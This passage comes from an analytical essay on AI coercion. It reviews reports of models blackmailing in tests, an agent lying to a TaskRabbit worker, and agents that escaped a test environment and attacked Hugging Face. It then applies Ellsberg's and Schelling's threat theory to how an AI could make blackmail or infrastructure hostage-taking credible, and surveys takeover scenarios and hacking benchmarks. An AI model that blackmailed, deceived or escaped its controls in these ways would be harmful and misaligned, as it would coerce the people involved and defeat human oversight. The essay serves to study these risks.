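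They also suspect that a frightening scenario can make an ordinary result look sinister. If a researcher tells a model to recommend dessert A but also tells it that dessert B is better, the model may waver between the two. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be doing much the same thing, but only the second result gets cited as a danger to humanity. A researcher could test blackmail in this way by keeping the conflict between goals and replacing the affair with something harmless, such as a chance to jump the queue for a printer. If the model jumped the queue about as often as it blackmailed, the original experiment probably measured how models handle conflicting instructions. That result would still be worrying, because an agent that treats blackmail like queue-jumping would be dangerous in an office where it could learn people's secrets.

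Anecdotes also mislead, because people leave out the awkward details when they retell them. In a famous example, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, and told him that it had a vision impairment. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) goes back to the transcripts and reports that the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human, supplied the TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the false name Mary Brown, and dealt with the worker on its behalf. When it lost track of the job, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas. The model does seem to have invented the lie about its eyesight itself.

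*Lessons from a Chimp* finally objects to words like "willing" and "pretending", which imply that a model has beliefs and wishes. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, whose character's violence is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, call language models "plot extenders", which continue a story from within and can't judge from outside whether it makes sense. On that account, a model given an inbox that reveals an affair and a plan to replace the AI writes blackmail because that continues the story.

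Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously, and they acknowledge that AI models, unlike chimps, are improving every few months. They also argue that a model that can scheme but has no tendency to do so is less worrying, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. That argument holds only if the people giving the orders mean well, because a fully compliant model would also write threats for an extortionist. Removing any tendency to scheme would therefore not reduce the danger of people using AI to coerce.

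### The people who set it up

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately escaped a test environment, and many of them helped hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Headlines described the agents as rogue. Moody (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the word is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait and hides more important issues.

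People made each of the decisions that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, although nobody told the agents to do it. Eryk Salvaggio describes some of those decisions in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. OpenAI wanted to see how well its models could hack, so it turned off their safety mechanisms. It gave them 898 puzzles, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and no way to quit. About 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could use a tool that fetched software from the internet, and they found a flaw in it. According to Salvaggio, OpenAI wasn't monitoring them.

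The same could be true of a threat to the technician. A developer trained the model, and the technician's company let it read everyone's mail when it may have needed only the server logs. Somebody told it to finish a three-week calculation no matter what, and somebody else let it write to staff without a person checking the messages. A different decision at any of these points might have prevented the threat.

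With so many people involved, each can blame another. Kate Crawford, an AI researcher quoted in Ahmed's *'Going rogue'* (2026), calls this "accountability laundering". The designer, the company that deploys the system, its business client and the end user can all say that nobody yet knows who is responsible. Ahmed thinks the word "rogue" helps technology companies shift blame, because humans seem less responsible once the public believes that the agents act autonomously.

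The remedies that follow from this view are fairly ordinary. If the technician's employer or the AI's developer had to pay for the harm, both would have a reason to limit what the agent could read and whom it could contact. The law would first have to settle who owes what. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Sap and colleagues had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and could run code. The study left open questions about who had delegated what authority and who was responsible for harm.

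Product design could help prevent harm. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) argues that how an AI interprets and achieves a goal matters as much as whether it achieves it. An agent that finished a calculation by blackmailing a technician would score well on a test of results alone, but badly if the test also covered its methods. When a person has ordered the threat, the police also have someone to arrest and perhaps a payment to trace.

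### Threats that nobody ordered

The technician who opens the message may lose her job if she refuses, whether or not the AI "means" what it has written. Nozick's definition of coercion requires a threatener with an aim, so a philosopher who thinks that software has no aims might say that nobody has coerced her, but she still has to decide what to do on Friday. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is sceptical of stories about AIs with a will to survive, but she told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to somebody's bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

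It may not matter much where the AI got its goal. After the Hugging Face attack, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley said that the models had not developed an agenda of their own. In *Going rogue*, Häggström largely accepts that description but finds it misleading as reassurance. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips destroys everything else because it pursues that one instruction relentlessly. By Buckley's standard, that AI would not have gone rogue. An AI told to finish a calculation at all costs could likewise threaten the technician without having formed a wish to survive.

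Mitchell doubts that intelligence works like this. Someone fetching a cup of coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources so that nobody can stop them. This is a good objection to the idea that any capable AI must seek power, but in the Hugging Face attack, three months after the Quanta essay, agents went to great lengths for a test score.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how agents in a routine hacking test took sustained action against real people and organisations that nobody had authorised. One agent invented online identities to press a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

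One reason to blame the set-up is that the testers had disabled some safety filters and given the agents access to the internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that the testers hadn't explicitly told the agents what not to do there. But very few people who set up an agent to manage their email will think to tell it not to blackmail anyone.

Punishment works badly against AI threats that no one intended, because fear of prison deters people but not software. A company that neither wanted nor knew about its agent's threat probably hasn't committed blackmail under a law written for people who make demands for gain. Fortune (2025) reported that the European Union's AI legislation focused on how people use models, not on stopping the models themselves from misbehaving. If companies ran a million mail-reading agents, and each had a one in 100,000 chance of writing a threat in a given year, about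 ten people a year would receive such threats, and arresting extortionists would not lower that number.

Liability works better, since a court can make a company pay for harm it didn't intend. A developer facing such claims might find the fault and correct it in every copy at once. However, someone has to trace the threat to a company that can pay, which would be hard if the agent were running on stolen servers. Liability also depends on courts that can enforce their judgments, and there might be no such courts after an AI takeover.

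### What this view predicts

Part of the dispute over the word "rogue" is about language and may never be settled. Moody admits that the agents' behaviour is hard to describe without human-sounding words, since the agents pressed one another to accept "sacrifices" for the group. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke (2026) offers a more useful test: which way of thinking better predicts what the agents do. In Goedecke's view, anyone who treated the agents as roughly human-like would have expected them to form hierarchies, make sacrifices and argue, whereas those who saw only programs needed a new theory for each behaviour.

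If people are the main danger, AI-written threats should mostly demand things that people want, such as money, sexual images or a rival's silence. Repeated threats that benefited only an AI, such as demands to leave unneeded servers switched on, would be strong evidence against this view, because we would expect them if AIs came to rely on coercion for their own ends. If capable AIs prefer to pay people, persuade them or hide what they are doing, such threats should be rare until an AI is nearly ready to take over or is about to lose its position.

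The amount of coercion should also depend more on how many criminals can use AI cheaply than on how well the best models can act alone. A mediocre model that anyone can download and run without safeguards might do more harm than a far better one that its developer monitors closely. Arresting gangs and cutting off their payments should reduce coercion, but wouldn't if the threats came from AIs acting for themselves.

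On this view, AI agents should rarely make threats that nobody ordered. Such threats should nearly disappear if a company lets its agent give up on a task, explicitly forbids threats and keeps the agent out of private mail. If agents still threatened people under those conditions, it would be hard to blame a contrived test or a careless employer.

Crime figures alone can't settle the matter, because an AI that wanted to stay hidden could pose as an ordinary criminal and ask for money. Investigators would have to find out who received the money and what it was used for. Even a long record of purely human extortion would show only where the danger has been so far, since an AI waiting for a better moment would have left no cases.

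## Whether a threat from an AI can be believed

Before Friday, the technician has to guess whether the sender of the message will write to her employer if she switches off the server, and whether the sender will keep quiet if she leaves it on. In the late 1950s, economists worked out how guesses like these should affect a person's decision. They were mostly thinking about nuclear weapons, but their reasoning applies to an AI with little adjustment.

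### The critical risk

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, which began as a lecture in Boston in 1959, treats coercion as a small game. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can punish or accept the result. Suppose giving in would cost the technician *c* and the punishment would cost her *h*, and she thinks the sender would punish a refusal with probability *q*. Refusing then costs her *qh* on average, so she does better to give in if

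*q* > *c*/*h*.

Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. Suppose she rates the harm of leaving the server on at 20 (she would have to lie to her manager and might be reprimanded) and the harm of losing her job at 100. Her critical risk is then 0.20, so she should give in if she thinks the chance of exposure is greater than one in five, even if she thinks the threat is probably a bluff.

This assumes that complying makes her safe. If the sender might expose her anyway, with probability *r*, then complying costs her *c* + *rh*, and the condition becomes

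*q* − *r* > *c*/*h*.

With *r* = 0.15, she should give in only if *q* is above 0.35. With *r* above 0.80, she should refuse even if she is certain that refusal will bring punishment.

A weak threat can work when *c* is low. *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013), by the economist Tim Harford, describes a woman who put a glass of colourless liquid on a bank counter in December 1958 with a note saying it was acid. The teller gave her a bagful of money. Harford points out that throwing the acid would have gained her nothing except a longer sentence, but the money belonged to the bank, so the teller lost almost nothing by handing it over. When police caught the woman at a later robbery, her glass held tap water. An AI that needed servers, keys or signatures would mostly be dealing with people who, like the technician, look after somebody else's property, and many of them would have a low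 critical risk.

When *c* is high, a threat can fail even if the threatener is very powerful. *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970) compares the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with the American attempt, from 1964, to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The Soviet Union could remove its missiles from Cuba without endangering its own survival. American officials wrongly thought that North Vietnam also had less at stake than the United States. In Ellsberg's terms, North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher than the Soviet Union's had been, the risk it perceived was much lower, and the United States could do very little to change either. An AI's demand that a technician provide an extra week of electricity would resemble the demand over Cuba, while a demand that a government give up control of its army would resemble the one over Vietnam.

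The technician may also expect further demands. If she thinks leaving the server on will lead to three more demands of the same size, she loses 80 by giving in, and her critical risk rises to 0.80. All these numbers are her own estimates, and the AI has to guess them. For this reason, Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art and lies beyond the scope of logic.

### After a threat has failed

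Suppose the technician switches off the server anyway. Sending the old email to her employer won't turn the server back on, and it would give investigators something to trace. If she sees this in advance, she will think *q* is low. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) says the distinctive feature of such threats is that the threatener has no incentive to carry them out, either before the event or after. The threatener does have an incentive to become bound to carry them out, because a threat that works never has to be fulfilled.

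Some threats don't have this weakness. Schelling sets apart those that only tell the target what the threatener would want to do anyway, such as a shop's warning that it will match a rival's price cut. If the email would get the technician suspended before Friday, and nobody else knew how to do her job, exposing her would itself save the server, so she would have good reason to believe the threat. But the AI might then do better to send the email without warning her.

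Harford's column gives another reason to doubt blackmailers, from the judge Richard Posner. A victim who isn't a criminal can go to the police. If she goes at once, the blackmailer can't reveal her secret without risking a longer sentence, and if he reveals it first, she has nothing left to lose by reporting him. Deletion or retraining is the equivalent of a longer sentence for an AI, so its threats are easier to believe if the company is about to replace it anyway.

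Blackmail is also easier to carry out than the threats Schelling had in mind. A government that carries out a nuclear threat may lose its own cities. An AI only has to send an email, so a slight motive or a malfunction would be enough. The technician therefore can't infer that she is safe just because punishing her would gain the AI nothing.

### How an AI could bind itself

Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can become irrevocably bound to carry it out, put up something that will be lost if it isn't carried out, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or be or seem irrational. Schelling's examples of commitment include staking a reputation, signing a contract with a third party, and handing the matter to an agent who is paid to carry out the punishment. An AI differs from the threateners they discuss because people can copy, alter or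 shut it down, and it has no legal standing.

A criminal gang can make its threats believable by publishing the files of every company that refuses to pay, which shows the next company what to expect. An AI in hiding can't build such a reputation without revealing that it exists. Copies of a model tend to behave alike, so if newspapers reported that one copy had carried out a threat, people might take threats from the others more seriously. But the developer could then retrain the model, and the version that earned the reputation would no longer exist.

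Schelling also suggests dividing a threat into small steps, so that the threatener can carry out the first few as a lesson. This builds a reputation with the victim without anyone else having to know. But carrying out those steps uses up some of the leverage, and a victim who has already suffered them may decide to report the rest of the threat.

If the threat is carried out automatically, the threatener no longer has to decide whether to go through with it. Schelling compares commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", because the threatener leaves only the other side able to prevent the harm. A program that sends the threatened email if the server is shut down would do this, and it might still run after the company had deleted the AI. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible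 when automated systems back them, because people then have less control.

But the technician has only the AI's word that such a program exists. A bluffing AI would write her the same message, and an honest one that showed her the program would also be showing her employer what to delete. If the AI can cancel the program, it has the usual reasons to do so after a refusal. If it can't, the release may go ahead even though the technician has obeyed, since the program can't distinguish a power cut on Saturday from a refusal. Automatic release therefore raises *r* as well as *q*.

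An AI mostly can't use contracts to commit itself. Schelling points out that a company's "right" to be sued is a power to make promises, since nobody would lend it money if they couldn't take it to court. An AI can't be a party to a lawsuit, and no court would enforce an agreement to blackmail somebody anyway. Smart contracts don't need a court. They are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out when set conditions are met. In *The Ring of Gyges* (2016), Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi warned that criminals who don't trust one another could use them to do business, for example in stolen secrets. An AI could in principle use a smart contract without a legal identity, and shutting down the AI wouldn't cancel the contract. The AI could even use one to put up a forfeit, as in Ellsberg's second method.

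A smart contract can act only on facts that a computer can check. It can confirm that someone has made a payment or published a file, but not that a blackmailer has deleted every copy of a file, which is what the victim most wants to know. Smart contracts would therefore add more credibility to an AI's threats than to its promises.

A threatener would commit itself most completely by letting the victim read its mind. Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium* studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Tennenholtz showed that they can cooperate even if they play only once. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and cheats otherwise. A player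 who submits anything else gets cheated, so neither has a reason to change.

A program could make a threat in the same way, and an opponent that read it would know the threat was real. The opponent could also submit a program that never yields, and a threatener that read it would know that threats were useless. Which side gains depends on who can commit first. But the technician can't submit a program or check that the one she reads is the one the AI is running. Even developers can't reliably tell what a language model will do by inspecting the numbers that make it up. This kind of commitment is more plausible between two AI agents built so that each can check the other than between an AI and a person.

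Ellsberg's last two methods may suit an AI best, because they require no proof. People don't know what an AI wants or how it weighs its own deletion, and many have read that models blackmailed fictional executives in tests. A technician with a critical risk of 0.20 will give in if she thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the AI is vengeful enough to carry out its threat. Schelling similarly argued in *Arms and Influence* that how badly a threat would hurt the threatener need not matter much, provided that the target believes it. But the same uncertainty makes the AI's promises doubtful. If the technician thinks it might expose her out of spite, she may also think it might expose her after she has obeyed.

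### When paying doesn't end the threat

*Credible Commitments* notes that a threat becomes a burden to whoever made it when it fails, whereas a promise becomes one when it succeeds. Once the technician has left the server on, the AI has what it asked for, and keeping its promise means giving up leverage that it could use again.

Criminals who steal data have broken such promises on a large scale. In February 2024, hackers working with a gang called ALPHV, or BlackCat, attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments for much of the United States. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid $22 million in bitcoin. The gang's leaders apparently disappeared with the money without paying the partner who had carried out the attack, and the partner said he still had the data. In April, a second group, RansomHub, demanded another payment and published samples. UnitedHealth had paid a group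 that could not, or would not, control everyone who held a copy of the data.

A video of somebody deleting stolen data can't prove that no other copies exist. PowerSchool, which makes software for schools, paid a hacker who had stolen student and teacher records in December 2024, and the company saw a video that seemed to show the hacker deleting them. In May 2025, several school districts received new demands, with samples that matched the stolen records.

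In February 2024, police seized servers belonging to LockBit, another extortion gang. Britain's National Crime Agency reported that the servers still held data from victims who had paid.

These cases show why a victim should not set *r* at zero, and why fewer companies now pay. They don't show how often criminals break their word, because nobody hears about the bargains they keep, and a criminal who holds on to data may not publish it. An AI's promise would be even harder to trust. If several copies of it had read the technician's email, a promise from one would not bind the others, and a later version might not honour it either.

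An AI that expected to need the technician again would have a reason not to reveal her secret, since doing so would end its hold over her. It would be more likely to betray her by making a second demand. By then it may have more leverage, because she has also deceived her employer about the server. If exposure would now do her 150 units of harm and the next favour would do her 20, her critical risk has fallen from 0.20 to about 0.13.

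Schelling noticed that guilt of this kind can also support a promise. A kidnapper may want to free a prisoner but fear that the prisoner will go to the police. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that each could ruin the other. The technician and the AI would be in a similar position after her first favour. Neither could expose the other without risk, though she might decide that confessing was better than doing favours indefinitely.

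A threatener that can't assure its target that compliance will spare her may provoke an attack. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) applies the idea of critical risk to nuclear war, where it is the probability of an American attack above which the Soviet Union would do better to strike first. The threshold is low if American weapons are easy to destroy on the ground, because striking first then brings a large advantage. An AI with a single copy on a single server is also very easy to destroy, so a technician who expects it to expose her whatever she does has a strong reason to switch it off immediately.

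### Threats between language models

Payne's study shows how language models use threats against one another. He had three of them (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

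The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", or a little under one per turn. The opponent de-escalated on the following turn after 77 of them (27 per cent). Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of nuclear moves, and less often after a model actually used tactical nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to act on them. Claude made 34 but carried them out more consistently, and its opponents took its warnings more seriously. Its threats worked only slightly more often, 29 per cent of the time against 27 per cent for GPT-5.2. This suggests that disbelief was not the main reason threats failed.

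A more likely explanation is that the models had too much to lose by giving in. In the scenarios they were given, players would lose their allies or their place in the world if they backed down, and in one case defeat would destroy their government. The rules also gave territory to whichever side acted more aggressively on a turn. In Ellsberg's terms, *c* was very high. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing badly. The mildest option they chose was to return their forces to where they had started, which they did 45 times.

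A success rate of 27 per cent therefore means little for the technician, whose *c* is 20. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Payne warns that 21 games are too few to give statistical confidence in every finding. The targets were also models, not people.

The games suggest that models can manage their credibility without being told to. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. Once it moved to nuclear options, it usually went further than it had signalled. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that opponents learned to ignore its signals, and it lost all four such games against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. In one of these, its actions had fallen short of its signals for many turns, and Gemini dismissed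 its last warning as a bluff just before it launched a large nuclear attack. An AI's record of empty threats may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do when it is about to lose.

### The guard and the simulated copies

Stuart Armstrong's 2010 post *The AI in a box boxes you*, on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that seems to have no leverage. It runs on an isolated computer and can only talk to its guard, Dave, who could let it out. The AI tells Dave that if he refuses, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him. It will start each copy in the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then, and torture those that refuse to release it for a thousand subjective years each. It then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

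The argument turns a threat against others into a threat against Dave himself. If the copies have exactly his experiences, he cannot tell from anything he sees or remembers whether he is the original. With three million copies, and no reason to favour one possibility over another, he should put the chance that he is the original at about one in three million. He is then almost certainly one of the copies that will be tortured if they refuse.

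The AI would first have to make the copies. It could hardly reconstruct a whole mind from a typed conversation, and it would need enough computing power to run millions of copies. Some philosophers also deny that a simulation could be conscious. Dave might still worry that he is wrong about one of these points, especially if the AI is much cleverer than he is.

The commitment problem is at least as serious. Dave can't see inside the computer, so he couldn't tell a bluff from a real threat. Once he has refused, torturing the copies gains the AI nothing, not even a reputation for carrying out threats, because nobody outside would know. An AI that only wanted to get out would therefore bluff rather than go to the trouble of torturing the copies.

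The full condition for giving in is *q* − *r* > *c*/*h*. If *h* is a thousand years of torture, *c*/*h* is close to zero, even though *c* includes whatever a freed AI might do to everybody else. Dave's decision then depends almost entirely on whether refusing makes torture more likely than complying does. Even a tiny *q* can be enough to justify giving in, but only if *r* is smaller still. An AI willing to torture millions of people to get its way would have far more computers once it was free, so Dave has no obvious reason to think that he or his copies would be safer if he complied.

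The example also shows the problem with judging each threat separately. Someone who gives in whenever the threatened punishment, *h*, is large enough will give in to anyone who describes a severe enough one, and describing a worse punishment takes no effort. If a guard always switches off an AI that threatens him, the AI has no reason to make threats.

### A policy of never giving in

Schelling describes several ways for a target to make threats useless. She can do what a threat would forbid before anyone makes the threat, share the risk with others, or appear too stubborn or too ignorant to respond. She can also make herself impossible to reach, since a kidnapper can't collect a ransom from relatives he can't contact. She has to do these things before the threatener is committed, because showing disbelief after the program that carries out the threat has started running guarantees that both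 sides lose.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* divides a simple case of extortion into three decisions: what to threaten, whether to give in, and whether to carry out the threat. It looks for ways to change each so that threats become less attractive. A policy of refusal works on the second decision. Suppose the threatener gains *g* if the target complies, which happens with probability *p*, and loses *e* if she refuses. The threat is worth making only if

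*pg* > (1 − *p*)*e*, or equivalently *p* > *e*/(*g* + *e*).

If the technician's refusal would expose a hidden AI and make it lose nine times what it hopes to gain, the AI must be at least 90 per cent sure that she will comply for the threat to be worth making. A modest reputation for stubbornness would be enough to deter it. A criminal who loses only a ninth of the possible gain if refused needs a 10 per cent chance of success, and one who loses nothing will threaten anybody who might pay. The risk of refusal therefore deters a cautious AI much more than it deters a gang that sends out thousands of messages.

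*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates the argument with a blackmailer whose program will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1 million each. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it. The blackmailer can predict the victim perfectly, and starts the program only if the victim would pay. A victim who would pay because $1,000 is less than $1 million is therefore blackmailed and loses $1,000, while one who would refuse is never blackmailed. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that refusing is the rational choice.

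The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz replied in 2018 that this confuses two questions. A reputation for refusing is useful, he argued, but that doesn't make it rational to refuse once the letter has arrived and refusal would be ruinous. Both sides agree that people would benefit from committing in advance to refuse, if they can, so the dispute matters more in practice for someone who hasn't thought about blackmail until the message arrives.

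Real blackmailers don't predict perfectly, so a person with a policy of refusing will sometimes suffer for it. With the technician's earlier figures (*c* = 20, *h* = 100 and *r* = 0.15) and *q* = 0.5, she loses 50 on average per threat if she refuses and 35 if she gives in, so on any single occasion she should give in. But if everyone knew that she always refused, she might receive fewer threats. The policy leaves her better off if it prevents more than 30 per cent of them, since 50 × 0.7 = 35. An AI that has read years of her email may be quite good at predicting what she would do. If so, it will mostly leave committed refusers alone and threaten people it expects to give in.

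A policy of refusal also has to leave room for ordinary bargaining, since a company that refused every demand with a penalty attached would soon have no suppliers. Nozick's baseline test depends only on what the target stands to lose. *Extortion and trade negotiations* also considers the threatener, who in extortion would be worse off carrying out the threat than letting the matter drop. A supplier who can't afford to sell at the old price doesn't meet that condition, because stopping deliveries is in the supplier's interest. But the target can't observe the other side's interests directly, and an AI could try to disguise extortion as trade.

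If the technician refuses and loses her job, the people who benefit most are other technicians whom the AI might have threatened next. A company or a government can take the benefit to others into account, which is the reasoning behind rules against paying ransoms. But the technician has her own rent to pay, and will probably refuse only if somebody has reduced what she stands to lose. If her employer had promised leniency to anyone who reported a threat, and this cut *h* from 100 to 40, her critical risk would rise from 0.20 to 0.50.

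## Whether an AI could hold infrastructure or lives hostage

A blackmailed technician can keep one server running, but only a government could call off an air strike on a data centre or hand over a power station. Few secrets are damaging enough to make a government do either, so an AI that wanted such things might instead threaten to shut down a power grid or a hospital network, or to release a disease.

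A government has options that the technician lacks. It can ration electricity, move patients to other hospitals, assign hundreds of engineers to the problem or send soldiers to the building where the AI runs. In Ellsberg's terms, the harm from refusing, *h*, might be thousands of deaths, but the harm from complying, *c*, is also very large if giving in would let the AI become too strong to resist later.

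Such a threat is also hard to hide. An AI may have to cut off some power to prove that it can, and everyone in the area would notice. It could privately phone a president, who might keep the call quiet to avoid a panic, but many officials would have to know before the government could do much about the demand.

Carrying out the threat might also harm the AI. If it blacks out the grid that its own servers use, it will shut down too when the backup generators run out of fuel. A deadly epidemic would have the same effect more slowly, because power stations need staff. Until AIs can manage without people, a government has good reason to doubt such threats. An AI could more believably threaten something it doesn't need, such as a hospital network, or the grid of a country where it has no servers.

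### Being left alone and being helped

Suppose an AI runs a data centre and warns that it will disable a city's hospital computers if anyone attacks the site. The government can comply by doing nothing, which is easy when officials disagree about what to do. But if every copy of the AI is in the data centre, destroying the site also removes the danger to the hospitals. For the threat to work, the AI needs copies elsewhere, and the government has to know that they exist without knowing where they are.

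Using the threat to get a new chip factory built would be much harder. Thousands of people would have to work on it for years, and any of them could work slowly or badly. Meanwhile, engineers could look for the weakness that gives the AI access to the hospitals, and the threat would no longer work once they fixed it.

An AI might therefore do best to combine threats with trade. In Karnofsky's scenario of a protected base, for example, the AIs deter attacks but buy their computing power.

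### Threats and attacks in published scenarios

Several writers have imagined in detail what escaped AIs would do. Their stories show what an AI would need before threatening mass harm was useful to it, though they are not evidence that any of these events will happen.

Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* describes an AI called U3 that secretly takes over its developer's data centres and comes to work about 1,000 times as fast as human experts. It uses forged messages and blackmailed Chinese officials to help start a war between the United States and China, then releases engineered diseases from 20 airports. It gives no warning and makes no demands until a fifth of the world's population has died, when it contacts heads of state and offers vaccines and resistant crops in return for surrender.

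This is an offer by Nozick's expected baseline, because a country that refuses is no worse off than it would have been anyway, but it is a threat by the moral baseline, because U3 caused the plague. Russia tests the samples and surrenders to U3. The United States and China ignore the proposal and then fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities.

A threat before the attack would have given governments time to search for U3's laboratories. U3 can also survive the collapse of civilisation, because it has hidden bases on every major continent and has protected criminal groups and cults who will work in them. An AI without such bases would need the people it was killing. Clymer calls the story a worst nightmare and says it isn't a prediction.

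*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a scenario in which about 100,000 weaker AIs are running outside human control by November 2026. Of these, 70 per cent try to make money. Another 3 per cent have destructive goals and attack power grids, water treatment plants and ports without demanding anything. Most of these attacks fail because the AIs hack only about as well as human professionals. It is human terrorists who plan to hold millions of people for ransom, using copies of a stronger model to develop a disease. The scenario lists coercion by the AIs, alongside payment, persuasion and deception, as a way to get people to help them past checks on who is renting computers.

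These AIs also have some protection that doesn't depend on threats. Governments can't eliminate them all without shutting down most data centres, which would cost the economy too much, so they go after the most harmful ones first. An AI that had spread through computers used by banks and hospitals would have similar protection.

In the short story *Scale was all we needed at first*, Google DeepMind's most advanced model escapes, and the company soon announces the escape. Within days, threats force people to deliver raw materials to unknown recipients, and attacks on public infrastructure begin. The AI, which calls itself ALICE, then phones the US president with demands, but the story ends before revealing them, so it is unclear whether the infrastructure attacks are meant as leverage over the government. One reader suggested that ALICE was stalling because people had discovered the escape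 before it could defend itself. Another thought that a superintelligent AI would foresee the bombing of data centres and wouldn't break out until it could strike with overwhelming force.

The clearest threat of mass harm comes in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have gained control of weapons in several countries and have helped terrorists make viruses. They estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over. They tell Elara-3, an AI that serves the United States, that they would prefer a settlement but are willing to use all their weapons to try to seize control. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have little interest in Earth, and the White House accepts a deal that gives Deep-2 half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter to keep for the United States and its allies.

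The deal looks poor if only the expected share of space matters. Refusing carries a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so the United States could expect to keep 90 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if it accepted. But a war would kill a great many people, and few presidents would risk that for distant galaxies. In Ellsberg's terms, *h* is enormous and *c* is small, at least for people alive today. Elara-3 also takes the threat more seriously because its opponents don't fear retaliation as human leaders do.

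Each side still has to trust the other to keep the bargain, so the three AIs design a fourth to enforce it. The fourth AI has to run on most of the world's AI chips. Until factories have made enough suitable chips, governments shut down about 90 per cent of the computing power used for AI. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the scenario's events were a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or that there might have been a world war.

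U3 expects to win and attacks without warning, whereas Agent-4 and Deep-2 bargain because they expect to lose. If real AIs behaved this way, a government that received a threat from one would have some reason to think it could still win. Refusing would still be dangerous, since the AI could kill millions of people before it lost.

### Breaking into a network

AI models have become much better at the hacking that threats to infrastructure would require. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network designed by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a much harder test that December, using a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control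 of the company's research systems without human help.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute took five months to design, build and secure the network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attempts, so money would hardly limit an AI that could run such a model.

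Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the conditions favoured the models. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team was watching for intruders or responding to them. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The network was small, had no real users and was hosted entirely on site, whereas most organisations now rely partly on cloud services.

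Other tests had more mixed results. Power stations and factories use industrial control systems, which differ from office networks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview solved a simulation of such a system in 3 of 10 attempts. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says the model did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, so AISI and Irregular may be using the word differently.

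### Keeping control of it

To hold a computer network hostage, an AI would have to keep the ability to do harm while the owners were trying to remove it. Breaking in would not be enough, because the owners can disconnect the network, restore it from backups or run some equipment by hand. The AI would also have to be able to stop the harm if the owners complied.

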